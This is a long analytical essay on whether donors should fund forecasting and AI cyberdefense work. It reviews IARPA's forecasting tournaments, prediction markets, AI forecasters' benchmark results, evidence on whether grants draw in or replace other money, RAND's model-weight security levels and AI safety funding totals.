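Judgmental forecasting also owes its main methods to a US government research agency, IARPA. From 2010 to 2015 it ran Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a program to find better ways of combining many people's judgments about world events. Investors have since put billions of dollars into prediction markets, and effective altruists have given forecasting perhaps $100 million. A donor considering adding to this needs to know what the earlier money produced and whether anyone used the results.

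### The ACE tournament

ACE began as a contest among five teams from universities and industry. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the teams recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year on political, economic and social events. Each team sent its combined forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, who later scored them with the Brier rule. IARPA wanted to beat the unweighted average of a benchmark group of forecasters by more than 50%.

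The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead, beat that average by about 70%. After two years, it had improved accuracy by more than the other four teams combined. IARPA dropped the other teams, presumably because they were so far behind.

Part of Good Judgment's advantage came from a one-hour online class, which made individual forecasters about 10% more accurate. The way it combined their answers also helped a great deal. The team gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed some of the results away from 50%, so an average of 70% might become 90%. That change lowers the Brier penalty from 0.09 to 0.01 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.49 to 0.81 if it doesn't. It therefore improves the average score only if such events happen more than 80% of the time. That may well be true when forecasters have different reasons for their answers,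 because each person's 70% leaves out what the others know.

Good Judgment was also better at keeping its volunteers than the other four teams, which struggled to find and retain enough people because forecasting took about an hour a week. Many of Good Judgment's volunteers spent dozens of hours a week on it, for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. At 20 hours a week, $200 a year is about 20 cents an hour, so these forecasts would cost far more at normal wages than the program's budget suggests.

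In April 2017, IARPA announced that anyone could download millions of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's four years of competition (IARPA, 2017). This supports the neglectedness objection for basic methods. The government wanted better forecasts for its own analysts, so it paid for the research and released the data without help from a philanthropist.

### Later programs and the problem of adoption

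IARPA followed ACE with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which research teams combined human and machine forecasts. *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2018), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, describes a smaller contest that ran beside it. Contestants had seven months to answer questions such as who would win Egypt's presidential election. They could use a continuous stream of forecasts from the same crowd whose forecasts went to the research teams. They competed for $200,000 in prizes, based on how accurate and early their answers were. IARPA wanted to see whether hobbyists could match well-funded teams. In 2020 the British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, an internal platform where officials make forecasts.

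Getting analysts and officials to use forecasts has been harder than improving the forecasts. The ACE case study reports that analysts often had no training in thinking about events numerically and were reluctant to give probabilities that someone could score. Letting forecasters stay anonymous helped, but that isn't possible for an analyst who briefs a minister in person. The case study describes forecasts that took hours instead of the days or weeks of traditional analysis, but it gives no example of an official who made a different decision because of one. The popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information has not held up well.

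If analysts were reluctant to use forecasts that were already fast and accurate, a donor would have added little by making the forecasts slightly more accurate. A grant to help an agency fit forecasts into its work might have added more, but only if someone inside the agency wanted them.

### Money in prediction markets

Private investors have spent far more than IARPA or philanthropists, mostly on exchanges. *Kalshi raises $1 billion to continue financial exchange expansion* (Dawson, 2026) reports that a November funding round valued Kalshi at $40 billion. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars.

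EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026) puts October trading on Polymarket's US platform at about $14.8 billion. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) gives October volumes of $98 billion and $15 billion for the two companies. The $15 billion matches EconoTimes' figure for Polymarket's US platform, so the $98 billion is probably Kalshi's. Kalshi would then have about 87% of the combined trading, close to the 89% US market share reported in CoinMarketCap's *Kalshi Controls 89% of U.S. Prediction Markets as Legal Battles Mount*.

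Trading volume greatly overstates what people spend on forecasting, because traders can buy and sell the same contract many times and the winners get the losers' stakes. Revenue is a better measure. Polymarket's revenue is running at more than $1.8 billion a year. That is at least $150 million a month, more than effective altruists are thought to have given to forecasting in total.

Most of the trading is on sports. Customers can bet on an individual basketball player's statistics or on whether the price of bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes, and neither forecast helps an official decide how to regulate AI. This fits the argument that traders' profits depend little on how useful a question is to anyone else.

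Still, markets provide free and fairly reliable forecasts on many popular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some very important areas.

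The case for a forecasting grant therefore depends on whether the donor counts this money. Suppose philanthropists spend $20 million a year on forecasting. Under the logarithmic model, adding Polymarket's $1.8 billion in revenue to the total makes the next dollar look about 90 times less valuable. That reduction is roughly right for a donor who wants to build another exchange or a general platform for questions about elections and interest rates. But it is much too large if the donor wants to ask biologists how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted attack, because almost none of Polymarket's revenue pays for that.

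### What philanthropists paid for

Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund paid for platforms and practical tools, research on methods, tournaments on subjects related to its other grants, and projects to get forecasts used in high-stakes decisions. Coefficient Giving has supported Metaculus, a platform where people forecast without betting money, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock and others founded to study forecasting and make it more useful to decision-makers.

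One critic roughly estimates that effective altruist funders have given forecasting nearly $100 million, but had not yet added up the individual grants and investments. The critic says that FRI has received tens of millions of dollars, that Metaculus continues to receive millions a year, and that millions more went to others, including Good Judgment, the tool-builder Sage and Manifold, a market that mostly uses play money. OpenAI alone has promised cyberdefense credits worth ten times that estimate.

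Coefficient Giving announced on 25 February 2026 that it was winding down the fund, less than three weeks after it had stopped taking applications for AI forecasting grants. It told applicants to expect fewer awards than it had planned. The fund closed on 30 March, though other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI, still make forecasting grants. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either announcement, and it says its own grantmakers predict the results of their grants and later check those predictions. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the fund's grants had failed.

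### The 2026 dispute over results

In 2026 effective altruists argued over whether this money had achieved anything. The critic who made the $100 million estimate wanted the funding to stop. They had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had made money on Polymarket, so they would have gained status if people thought forecasting was useful.

The critic argued that after so much spending, donors should be able to point to important decisions that forecasts improved. Donors to other causes can count hens that no longer live in cages, or malaria deaths that bed nets have prevented. It may have been reasonable to make several forecasting grants in the hope of one great success, but funders should stop if none appears. The critic thought effective altruists kept going partly because forecasting is fun. Moving a market on AI from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world's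 knowledge, even if nobody will act on the difference.

The critic also objected that donors paid for platforms and tools, which investors were going to fund anyway. If forecasts were very useful, the critic would expect donors to spend most of their money on teams of forecasters or on subsidies for markets on important questions. In this view, supporters of forecasting have a tool and are looking for problems to use it on, when they should start with a problem and ask which tool would help.

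In reply, FRI's chief executive acknowledged an obvious interest in the outcome and shared many of the concerns, but thought forecasting research had already influenced important decisions. Much of the evidence is confidential, including advice to senior US national security officials and work that informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models. FRI has shared the details mainly with its funders, who can judge them privately.

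The most specific public example is Coefficient Giving's request for proposals for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AI models to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and found that this progress would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. According to FRI's chief executive, these findings partly inspired the request, and Coefficient Giving's public announcement cited the tournament. FRI also points to citations in the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers.

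The executive said FRI differs from betting markets and general platforms because it asks what a policy would change, asks about events years away, and surveys experts whom governments already trust but who rarely use forecasting sites. On this view, a donor should compare FRI with research groups and think tanks whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. The executive conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and was uncertain whether forecasting research would achieve enough.

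Skeptics objected that people can cite a forecast without acting on it. AI companies might have adopted the same policies, or better ones, without FRI's advice. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was only 0.38%. Anyone who thinks the true risk is much higher will worry that FRI's influence has made companies too relaxed.

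The benchmark example is stronger evidence than a citation because it connects a forecast to a specific funding decision. But the funder supported FRI and already cared about AI, so it was unusually receptive. Without the forecast, it might still have asked for better benchmarks a few months later, once models' rising scores made the need obvious. The confidential examples could be much more important, but a donor who cannot see them should give them only modest weight. A large donor could ask FRI for access and check with the officials concerned.

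Another reply was that donors should judge the next grant separately from the old ones. Suppose forecasting has produced $10 million of benefits from $100 million of grants, and another $10 million would raise the benefits to $30 million. The grants together would still have cost more than they produced, but the new one would return twice its cost. This could happen if earlier grants produced accurate forecasts and the next one got them to the people who need them. The critic answered that people adopt very useful products quickly, as they did chatbots, and that anyone should be wary of a start-up that thinks it lacks only marketing. But useful things can also spread slowly, as seat belts and childproof medicine caps did, both of which took sustained campaigns.

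### Whether anyone needs the forecasts

The critic combined a claim about neglectedness with a claim about usefulness, and the evidence for each is different. Kalshi's success shows that investors will pay for platforms, but it is not evidence that forecasts improve policy, since its customers mostly bet on sport. FRI's influence on a funding decision is some evidence that forecasts can be useful, but it does not show that anyone needs to fund another platform.

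A grant has to pass both tests. Paying for more forecasts adds nothing if officials ignore them, even when there is no other funder. It may also add nothing when officials find the forecasts valuable, if an exchange or a ministry was about to provide the same ones.

The critic's point that few people pay for teams of forecasters bears on both claims. It is weak evidence that forecasts are useless when their benefits go to everyone, since nobody would pay enough for those forecasts anyway. It is stronger evidence when the organization paying would keep the benefits. A bank that could predict interest rates better would make money, and a defense ministry could avoid expensive mistakes. Good Judgment, now a company, does sell forecasts to private and public clients, but if forecasts were as valuable to large organizations as enthusiasts believe, more of them would probably be buying. In the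 2026 debate, a researcher who runs a platform for predicting the results of social science studies noted that organizations spending more than $100 billion a year between them are interested in forecasts. He or she expected the vast majority of interested organizations to do nothing substantial with the forecasts.

General platforms are the hardest forecasting work to defend, since they have private funders and have not clearly improved important decisions. FRI's surveys on AI policy have a stronger claim to being neglected. The evidence that they are used is weak, but a donor could pay for better evidence. For example, a grant could require a government office to write down its plans before it sees a set of forecasts, and then record what it changed.

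### How AI forecasters compare with people

FRI also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people on questions about future events. Its score is 100 for a forecaster who is always certain and always right, and 50 for one who answers 50% to everything. The formula is

score = 100 × (1 − √average Brier penalty)

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the following scores.

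| Forecaster | ForecastBench score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialized AI system | 68.8 |
| General public | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 |

The superforecasters' score corresponds to an average penalty of roughly 0.10, and the public's to about 0.14.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The start-up Cassi AI built the best of them, and xAI and Google DeepMind built others. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed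 one would appear by chance about 41% of the time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, while AI systems have kept improving. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers, and both practices make them more accurate. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, so it has a reason to defend them, but FRI acknowledges that its adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time. FRI planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in fall 2026.

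Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants can see the platform's forecast as it stood ten days before their answers are due. The answers of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with these forecasts.

Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting the market's answer unchanged would score 70.9 on this half of the test. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, though neither lead over the market is certain after correcting for the number of entrants tested. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 with the market's answer and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time.

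The basic models lack the search tools and other software that the best systems use, so those systems would probably do much better than 51.5. But a high score on questions with a market price does not show how well an AI system forecasts questions that nobody has bet on. This matters a great deal to donors, because many of the questions they might pay for have no market price.

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by holding new tournaments. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best of 173 AI bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. It hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy. In the second quarter of 2025 it had been −20.03.

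The professionals' lead shrank to 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, far too little to distinguish from chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Given these results and ForecastBench's, the best AI systems are probably now about as good as excellent human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

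### What cheap AI forecasts change

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to study a problem. Alexander also says that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized AI forecasters. FRI's chief executive thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. If a ministry wanted to know how each of 10 policies would affect 20 outcomes, it would need 200 forecasts. These would cost $1 million at $5,000 each, but $10,000 at a hundredth of that price, which many government offices could pay from their own budgets.

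Commercial incentives remove much of the case for grants that make AI forecasters more accurate on ordinary questions. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already sell AI forecasts, and anyone with a better forecaster can also profit by trading. Alexander's earlier post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes one founder whose system reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders who lost money are less likely to mention it, but stories like this attract investors.

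Such a grant can quickly lose its value. Coefficient Giving's last call for proposals allowed projects of up to two years, but five months after applications closed, FRI reported that specialized systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. A two-year project to match superforecasters on standard questions would have had more than a year left.

AI forecasters are less proven on conditional questions, such as what a policy would change. About a year before Alexander's article, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and FRI expected to have a better measure within months.

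Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose peace talks are equally likely to go well or badly, and a ceasefire follows 60% of the time if they go well and 10% if they go badly. Sanctions make no difference to the ceasefire, but the government lifts them 80% of the time when talks go well and 20% when they go badly. A ceasefire then follows in 50% of the cases where the government lifts sanctions and 20% of those where it keeps them. An official who saw these figures might wrongly conclude that lifting sanctions makes a ceasefire much more likely.

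A forecaster can avoid this mistake by comparing cases in which talks are going equally well. The chance of a ceasefire is then the same whether or not sanctions stay. Real decisions involve many such background factors, and ten factors with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations. That is too many forecasts to ask of a team of people, but an AI system could produce them fairly cheaply. The result would still depend on someone choosing the right factors.

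It is also hard to check these answers, since a government cannot both lift sanctions and keep them. FRI is trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what difference the decision makes. The real world is far more complicated, so success in the game would be only preliminary evidence. The results would still be useful to everyone who buys AI forecasts, but each company has more reason to pay for tests that favor its own product, so a donor could plausibly add something by funding independent tests like this.

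Forecasts of AI progress are another weak point. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year, and AI has since solved one. Safety funders use such forecasts to decide what to fund first, so errors could especially harm their work. Running the same forecasters more cheaply won't correct an error they share. FRI's longitudinal panel of AI experts may help by showing over several years who has been right, but people will have to make many decisions before the results are in.

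People get some of the benefits of forecasting by doing it themselves. Harford points out that a good exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through a problem together, and Tetlock and colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. An official who receives a probability from an AI gets neither benefit. A grant could pay for exercises in which officials question an AI forecast and make their own, but the officials would have to spend time on them.

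Cheap forecasts will also help settle the 2026 dispute. Until now, officials who ignored forecasts could reasonably blame the cost, the delay, or the risk of showing secret documents to outsiders. An AI system running on the government's own computers could remove most of these obstacles. If officials have such a system and still don't use it for important decisions, the critic will have been right that people had little need for the forecasts.

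## Whether philanthropic money draws in other money or replaces it

DARPA's contest attracted model credits from three AI companies. Safety donors hope to attract other money with much smaller sums, but they may instead pay for work that a company or an agency would have funded anyway.

### How a grant can attract other money

Suppose a group of hospitals would pay $5 million to run an AI repair tool on its medical devices, but only after someone shows that it works on one of them. The trial costs $300,000 and may fail. If it succeeds, every other hospital learns the result for free, so the group would rather wait for someone else to pay. A donor who funds a successful trial could attract the $5 million. Research can also help funders see where money is needed, as FRI's tournament may have done for AI benchmarks.

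Security standards make it easier to ask AI companies to spend more on security. A company's board may want better security without knowing how much is enough, and an insurer or regulator may be unable to compare AI companies' security. If a published standard lists the protections needed to stop a particular kind of attacker, boards, insurers and regulators can all insist on a specific level of protection. A few researchers might write the standard in a year, and each company could then spend far more to meet it than it cost to write.

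Training draws in other money more slowly. A donor might pay $100,000 to teach an experienced security engineer about AI hardware, and the company that hires the engineer then pays the salary for years. But if the company would have hired someone else for the same job, the donor has given it a better candidate without increasing its spending on security.

Donors can also offer to match what others give. This attracts new money only if the others would not have given anyway, and some evidence on a similar policy is discouraging. Many governments give tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into start-ups. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell's overview of her own research, reports that these credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18% but did not appear to create more high-tech firms or jobs. One reason was that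 company insiders and founders' relatives often received the tax credit for investments they would have made without it.

Finally, a grant can signal quality. Small donors who cannot afford to investigate an organization may trust a large funder that has done so.

### How a grant can replace other money

A donor's money is most likely to replace other money when it pays for something already in a budget. Companies can cut their own spending quickly, like the firm in the earlier example that spent a dollar less on security for every dollar it received. A government agency often takes longer to cut back, because a legislature has already set its budget for the year. But if a donor runs a service for two years, officials can more easily leave it out of the next budget.

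A grant can also bid up the pay of people who already do the work. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Firms without government money then have to pay scientists more, so they can afford less research. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30–50% too high.

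Security for advanced AI is a small enough field for this to matter. Suppose 50 people, the middle of Chaver's range, work full-time on the shortlist at a cost of $400,000 each a year. Suppose also that employers keep spending that $20 million and a donor adds $4 million. At current pay, the donation would cover the cost of ten more people. If nobody new can do the work this year, it only raises everyone's pay by 20%. If a 10% rise in pay attracts about 5% more people, pay rises by about 13% and the field gains about three people.

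### How donors and charities respond to government grants

Economists have mostly studied crowding out by asking whether people give less to charity when the government gives more. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. About two-thirds of the estimates showed lower donations where government support was higher, and one-third showed the opposite. An extra dollar of government support was associated with an average drop of 64 cents in donations in experiments, and an average rise of 6 cents in studies of real-world data.

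Both averages are imperfect guides to how donors behave outside a laboratory. Experiments can overstate crowding out because participants usually know what the government gave, while real donors often do not. Real-world data can understate it because events such as hurricanes lead both the government and the public to give more. In an earlier study by Payne, the estimate rose from no crowding out to about 50 cents per dollar of government funding after she used a method designed to remove this bias.

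In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) used a similar method on the tax returns of 8,062 US charities from 1985 to 2002. Most of the charities provided social services. An extra $1,000 in government grants reduced private donations by $727 because the charities cut back on fundraising, not because donors responded to the grants by giving less. Fundraising brought in more than $5 for each dollar the charities spent on it.

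| Effect of an extra $1,000 grant | Change in the charity's funds |
|---|---|
| The grant | +$1,000 |
| Donors' own response to the grant | +$45 |
| Donations lost because the charity raised less money | −$772 |
| Fundraising costs saved | +$137 |
| Net gain | +$410 |

The share of crowding out that comes from donors' own response, rather than from charities cutting their fundraising, depends on which charities the analysis includes, and was up to 30% in some versions. Charities may cut fundraising because their managers dislike it and watchdog groups penalize charities that spend a lot on it.

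Economists still disagree about the size of the effect. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking's *Crowding-out or crowding-in* compares four theories, including one that government grants signal quality, and concludes that none adequately explains why the results vary so much.

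The fundraising result is probably the most useful one for a safety donor, because a charity could respond to a private gift in the same way. For example, a cyberdefense nonprofit that receives $1 million may stop asking a technology company for money. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. A donor could set a similar condition or ask the nonprofit to keep up its fundraising. They estimate that a charity that kept up its fundraising would gain $1,045 from a $1,000 grant.

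### Early research grants and venture capital

The best evidence that a small grant can attract private money comes from a study of US Department of Energy research grants. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, studied more than 4,500 small firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. The first grant was worth up to $150,000 in 2013 and paid for about nine months of early work. Competitions averaged 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. Howell estimated the grant's effect by comparing firms just above and just below the cutoff, which should have been similar because officials ranked applicants without knowing how many would win.

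Howell (2014) found in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* that the grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. At $150,000 a grant, the government spent about $1.7 million for each additional firm that got venture capital. Some investors may have backed a grant winner instead of a similar firm that lost, in which case the grant redirected their money without adding any.

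*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) found that government grants to energy firms helped most when the firms were short of money, and concluded that the grants worked by paying for prototypes. The government's approval probably did not explain the effect. This is evidence against relying on a grant to attract other funding by signaling quality, although AI safety donors may give more weight to one another's judgments than energy investors do to the government's.

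Larger grants did much less. Firms that won the first grant could apply for up to $1 million more, but Howell found no measurable effect on their growth and only a small one on their patents per dollar. The comparison was weaker because too few firms applied to compare those on either side of a cutoff. It also lacked many of the best candidates, since almost 40% of first-round winners did not apply again, and these firms were disproportionately likely to have raised venture capital. Among larger firms that won many awards, the grants seem to have replaced private investment.

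An older study, Wallsten (2000), compared 367 winners in the same federal program with 90 rejected firms and found that the grants crowded out private research spending, according to Howell's slides for the National Academies. Howell had data on far more rejected applicants and could use their rankings, so her results deserve more weight, at least for energy start-ups.

The rules of a grant program can matter as much as its budget. The US Air Force used to ask firms for specific technologies, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it began running another competition in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. NBER reports that winning the open competition raised a firm's chances of getting venture capital and of selling its technology to the military, while winning the conventional one had no measurable effect on either. Part of the difference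 arose because the open competition attracted younger firms with less defense experience, but its effect was also larger among firms that entered both.

### Defense research and company research

Governments also affect how much established companies spend on research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years. To isolate the effect of government funding, it used changes in national defense research budgets, which often follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. Simply comparing industries would not show cause and effect, because governments may support industries that are already growing or ones that are struggling. When a defense budget rises, however, aerospace gets far more of the new money than textiles does, regardless of either industry's prospects.

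One study estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research raised private research spending in the same industry by 5–6%. In US aerospace, $3.0 billion of defense research in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar. The estimate from French data was smaller, with private spending rising about 3.5% for every 10% increase in government funding.

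Companies might have spent more on research because they expected to sell more weapons. Moretti and colleagues tested this by looking at military wages and at purchases other than research, which should also rise when demand is expected to grow. Neither was associated with more private research. They could not completely rule out this explanation, but they thought the evidence fit better with public research making private research cheaper or more productive.

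Public money can attract private money by covering fixed costs such as a laboratory, by producing knowledge that other firms can use, or by helping firms that cannot borrow. It replaces private money if both compete for a fixed number of specialists.

### Why donors may get a different response

None of these studies measures how a government or an AI company responds to a philanthropist. A taxpayer may give less to a charity that already receives some of their taxes, but a government has no such reason to respond to a private gift. Defense research in the United States cost $78 billion in 2016, enough to change what an entire industry does. A legislature may not notice a $1 million grant, so it is less likely to cut or increase a budget in response.

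A donor can probably learn more from why people responded to funding than from the exact size of the response. Charities cut fundraising because they dislike doing it, and start-ups raised venture capital because they had a working prototype. Those reasons could apply whoever provides the money. But the figure of 64 cents of private aerospace research for each public dollar is almost no help in estimating what Google would add to a donor's grant.

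Even a company that fully replaces a donor's money may pay for different work. Howell and colleagues studied researchers at 22 US universities whose federal funding fell. Private funders made up some of the loss, and the researchers then published less but were twice as likely to be inventors on a patent. Companies often want to own the results they pay for. If a donor stopped funding public tests of AI forecasters and a company hired the team, spending could stay the same while ministries that relied on the tests lost access to them.

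### RAND's security levels

Chaver gives two examples of outside research that AI companies later adopted. One is a report from the research nonprofit RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions. Chaver says the report became a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

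RAND (2024) describes 38 ways to steal model weights and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. The report is based partly on interviews with 32 experts. RAND published an interim version in 2023 and the final version at the end of May 2024.

RAND says only that "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for its report on weights. One likely supporter is Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. According to its *RAND Corporation*, it gave $10.5 million in October 2023 for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose. He put some of it into a fund for research on emerging technology and security. An earlier gift of $5.5 million, apparently from April 2023, also helped start a research fund. But neither organization links these gifts to the report. Even if the gifts did pay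 for it, they were flexible, so RAND might have used other money if it hadn't received them.

AI companies had begun writing security policies before the final report appeared. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Google DeepMind (2024) released its own on 17 May 2024, about two weeks before the final report, and included several levels of protection against theft of weights. The interim report could have influenced some of this work. The companies also influenced RAND, since 14 of the 32 experts were senior staff at leading AI companies. Matheny had a more direct connection to Anthropic, as one of the first trustees of the body it set up to elect much of its board.

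RAND points out that companies also had a commercial reason to protect their weights. It cites an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A company would try to protect an asset like that even without a standard, though it might not protect it from a determined foreign government.

The companies use RAND's levels in their current policies, but they have promised less than the levels might suggest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry meet roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, and plans to keep its own protections for such models at least as strong as those it already has.

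Google DeepMind has adopted a new security standard that supplements RAND's second level with measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept weaker security in some cases, such as when it matches what rivals use for similar models. The framework calls the security of frontier models "a global public good" and says that some protections do much less for society unless every company adopts them.

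RAND's report probably made it easier for companies and officials to agree on what good security means. No single company had much reason to write a standard for its rivals. But a policy can use RAND's terms even if the security budget doesn't grow. No one can measure how much money the report attracted unless Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose their security spending.

There may also have been some commercial investment. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, runs a company now called Irregular, which Chaver cites as an example of a start-up that develops and sells AI security. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* presents the report as joint work with RAND. Firms like Irregular can sell security to customers who want to reach a particular RAND level.

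### Checking where AI chips are

Chaver's other example is location verification, a way of checking roughly where an AI chip is. A chip could exchange messages with a server whose location is known. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply in 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Officials could use such checks to catch people who smuggle chips into countries where the United States bans their sale.

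According to Chaver, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, was the first to promote the idea publicly. The Trump administration later mentioned it in its AI Action Plan, and the chipmaker Nvidia developed it as a feature. If IAPS caused this, it persuaded a government and a very large company to spend their own money.

Chaver gives the order of events but no dates, grant amounts or evidence of what persuaded officials or Nvidia. The US government already wanted to enforce its export controls, so its own experts might have suggested location checks. Nvidia may have wanted to prevent stricter rules, or may already have been working on the feature privately. Chaver was also trying to recruit readers and may have picked the most encouraging examples.

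A donor to IAPS could claim credit for Nvidia's spending only if the grant made the research possible, the research influenced the plan, and the plan influenced Nvidia. If each step had a 50% chance given the previous ones, the chance that all three happened would be one in eight. That could still justify a small grant if the feature works and Nvidia spends heavily on it. A donor could improve the estimate by asking the officials who drafted the plan where they got the idea and asking Nvidia when its engineers began working on it.

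### When other money is likely to follow

A grant is most likely to attract other money when it covers a one-time cost that is keeping someone from buying what they already want. The hospital trial is an example if the hospitals have a budget for the tool and have agreed on what result would persuade them to buy it. Otherwise, even a successful trial may lead only to another request to the donor.

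Howell's findings support small first grants to new organizations that are short of money, and to applicants who can propose their own solutions, more than they support large follow-on grants or grants to repeat winners. But some public goods never find a buyer, so a donor may have to keep funding a successful nonprofit that provides them without expecting anyone else to contribute.

Crowding out is more likely when the recipient has already budgeted for the work or can easily get the money elsewhere. A donor can ask to see next year's draft budget before making an offer, and make the grant conditional on the recipient maintaining its own spending. When a skill is scarce, paying to train people or help them change careers is safer than paying existing specialists more. A grant to hire security engineers is especially likely to crowd out other work if they come from an AI company that cannot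 replace them.

The money that a grant attracts also had other possible uses. If a new standard leads an AI company to spend $10 million more on protecting weights, that money might come from advertising or from safety research. The donor should count only the improvement over what the company would otherwise have bought.

Donors could measure some of this by scoring applicants and asking those who narrowly won or lost, a few years later, what other funding they had raised. But for a good chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 19%, as in Howell's study, they would need roughly 240 winners and 240 similar applicants who lost. Few safety funders make that many cyberdefense or forecasting grants, so several would have to pool their records.

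## Whether other AI safety work is a better use of the money

The neglectedness objection is a comparison between two uses of the same money. Cyberdefense could be crowded and still be the best thing for a safety donor to fund if the alternatives are also crowded or do less good. The obvious alternatives are alignment research, tests of AI models, and policy work, all of which now get far more money from donors than they did two years ago.

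### What safety philanthropy spends

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for small grants, lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and were expected to give in 2026, as of 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Commitments, some for several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
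| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target, mostly for other donors' money |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | A plan, with over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Grants expected from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | The expected size of its first round |
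| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | Mostly estimates |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

The totals are rough. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving combines two public funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's own, narrower figure is $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving also commits money faster than its grantees spend it, since more than $70 million for the research group Redwood covers two years and $68 million for Epoch AI covers three.

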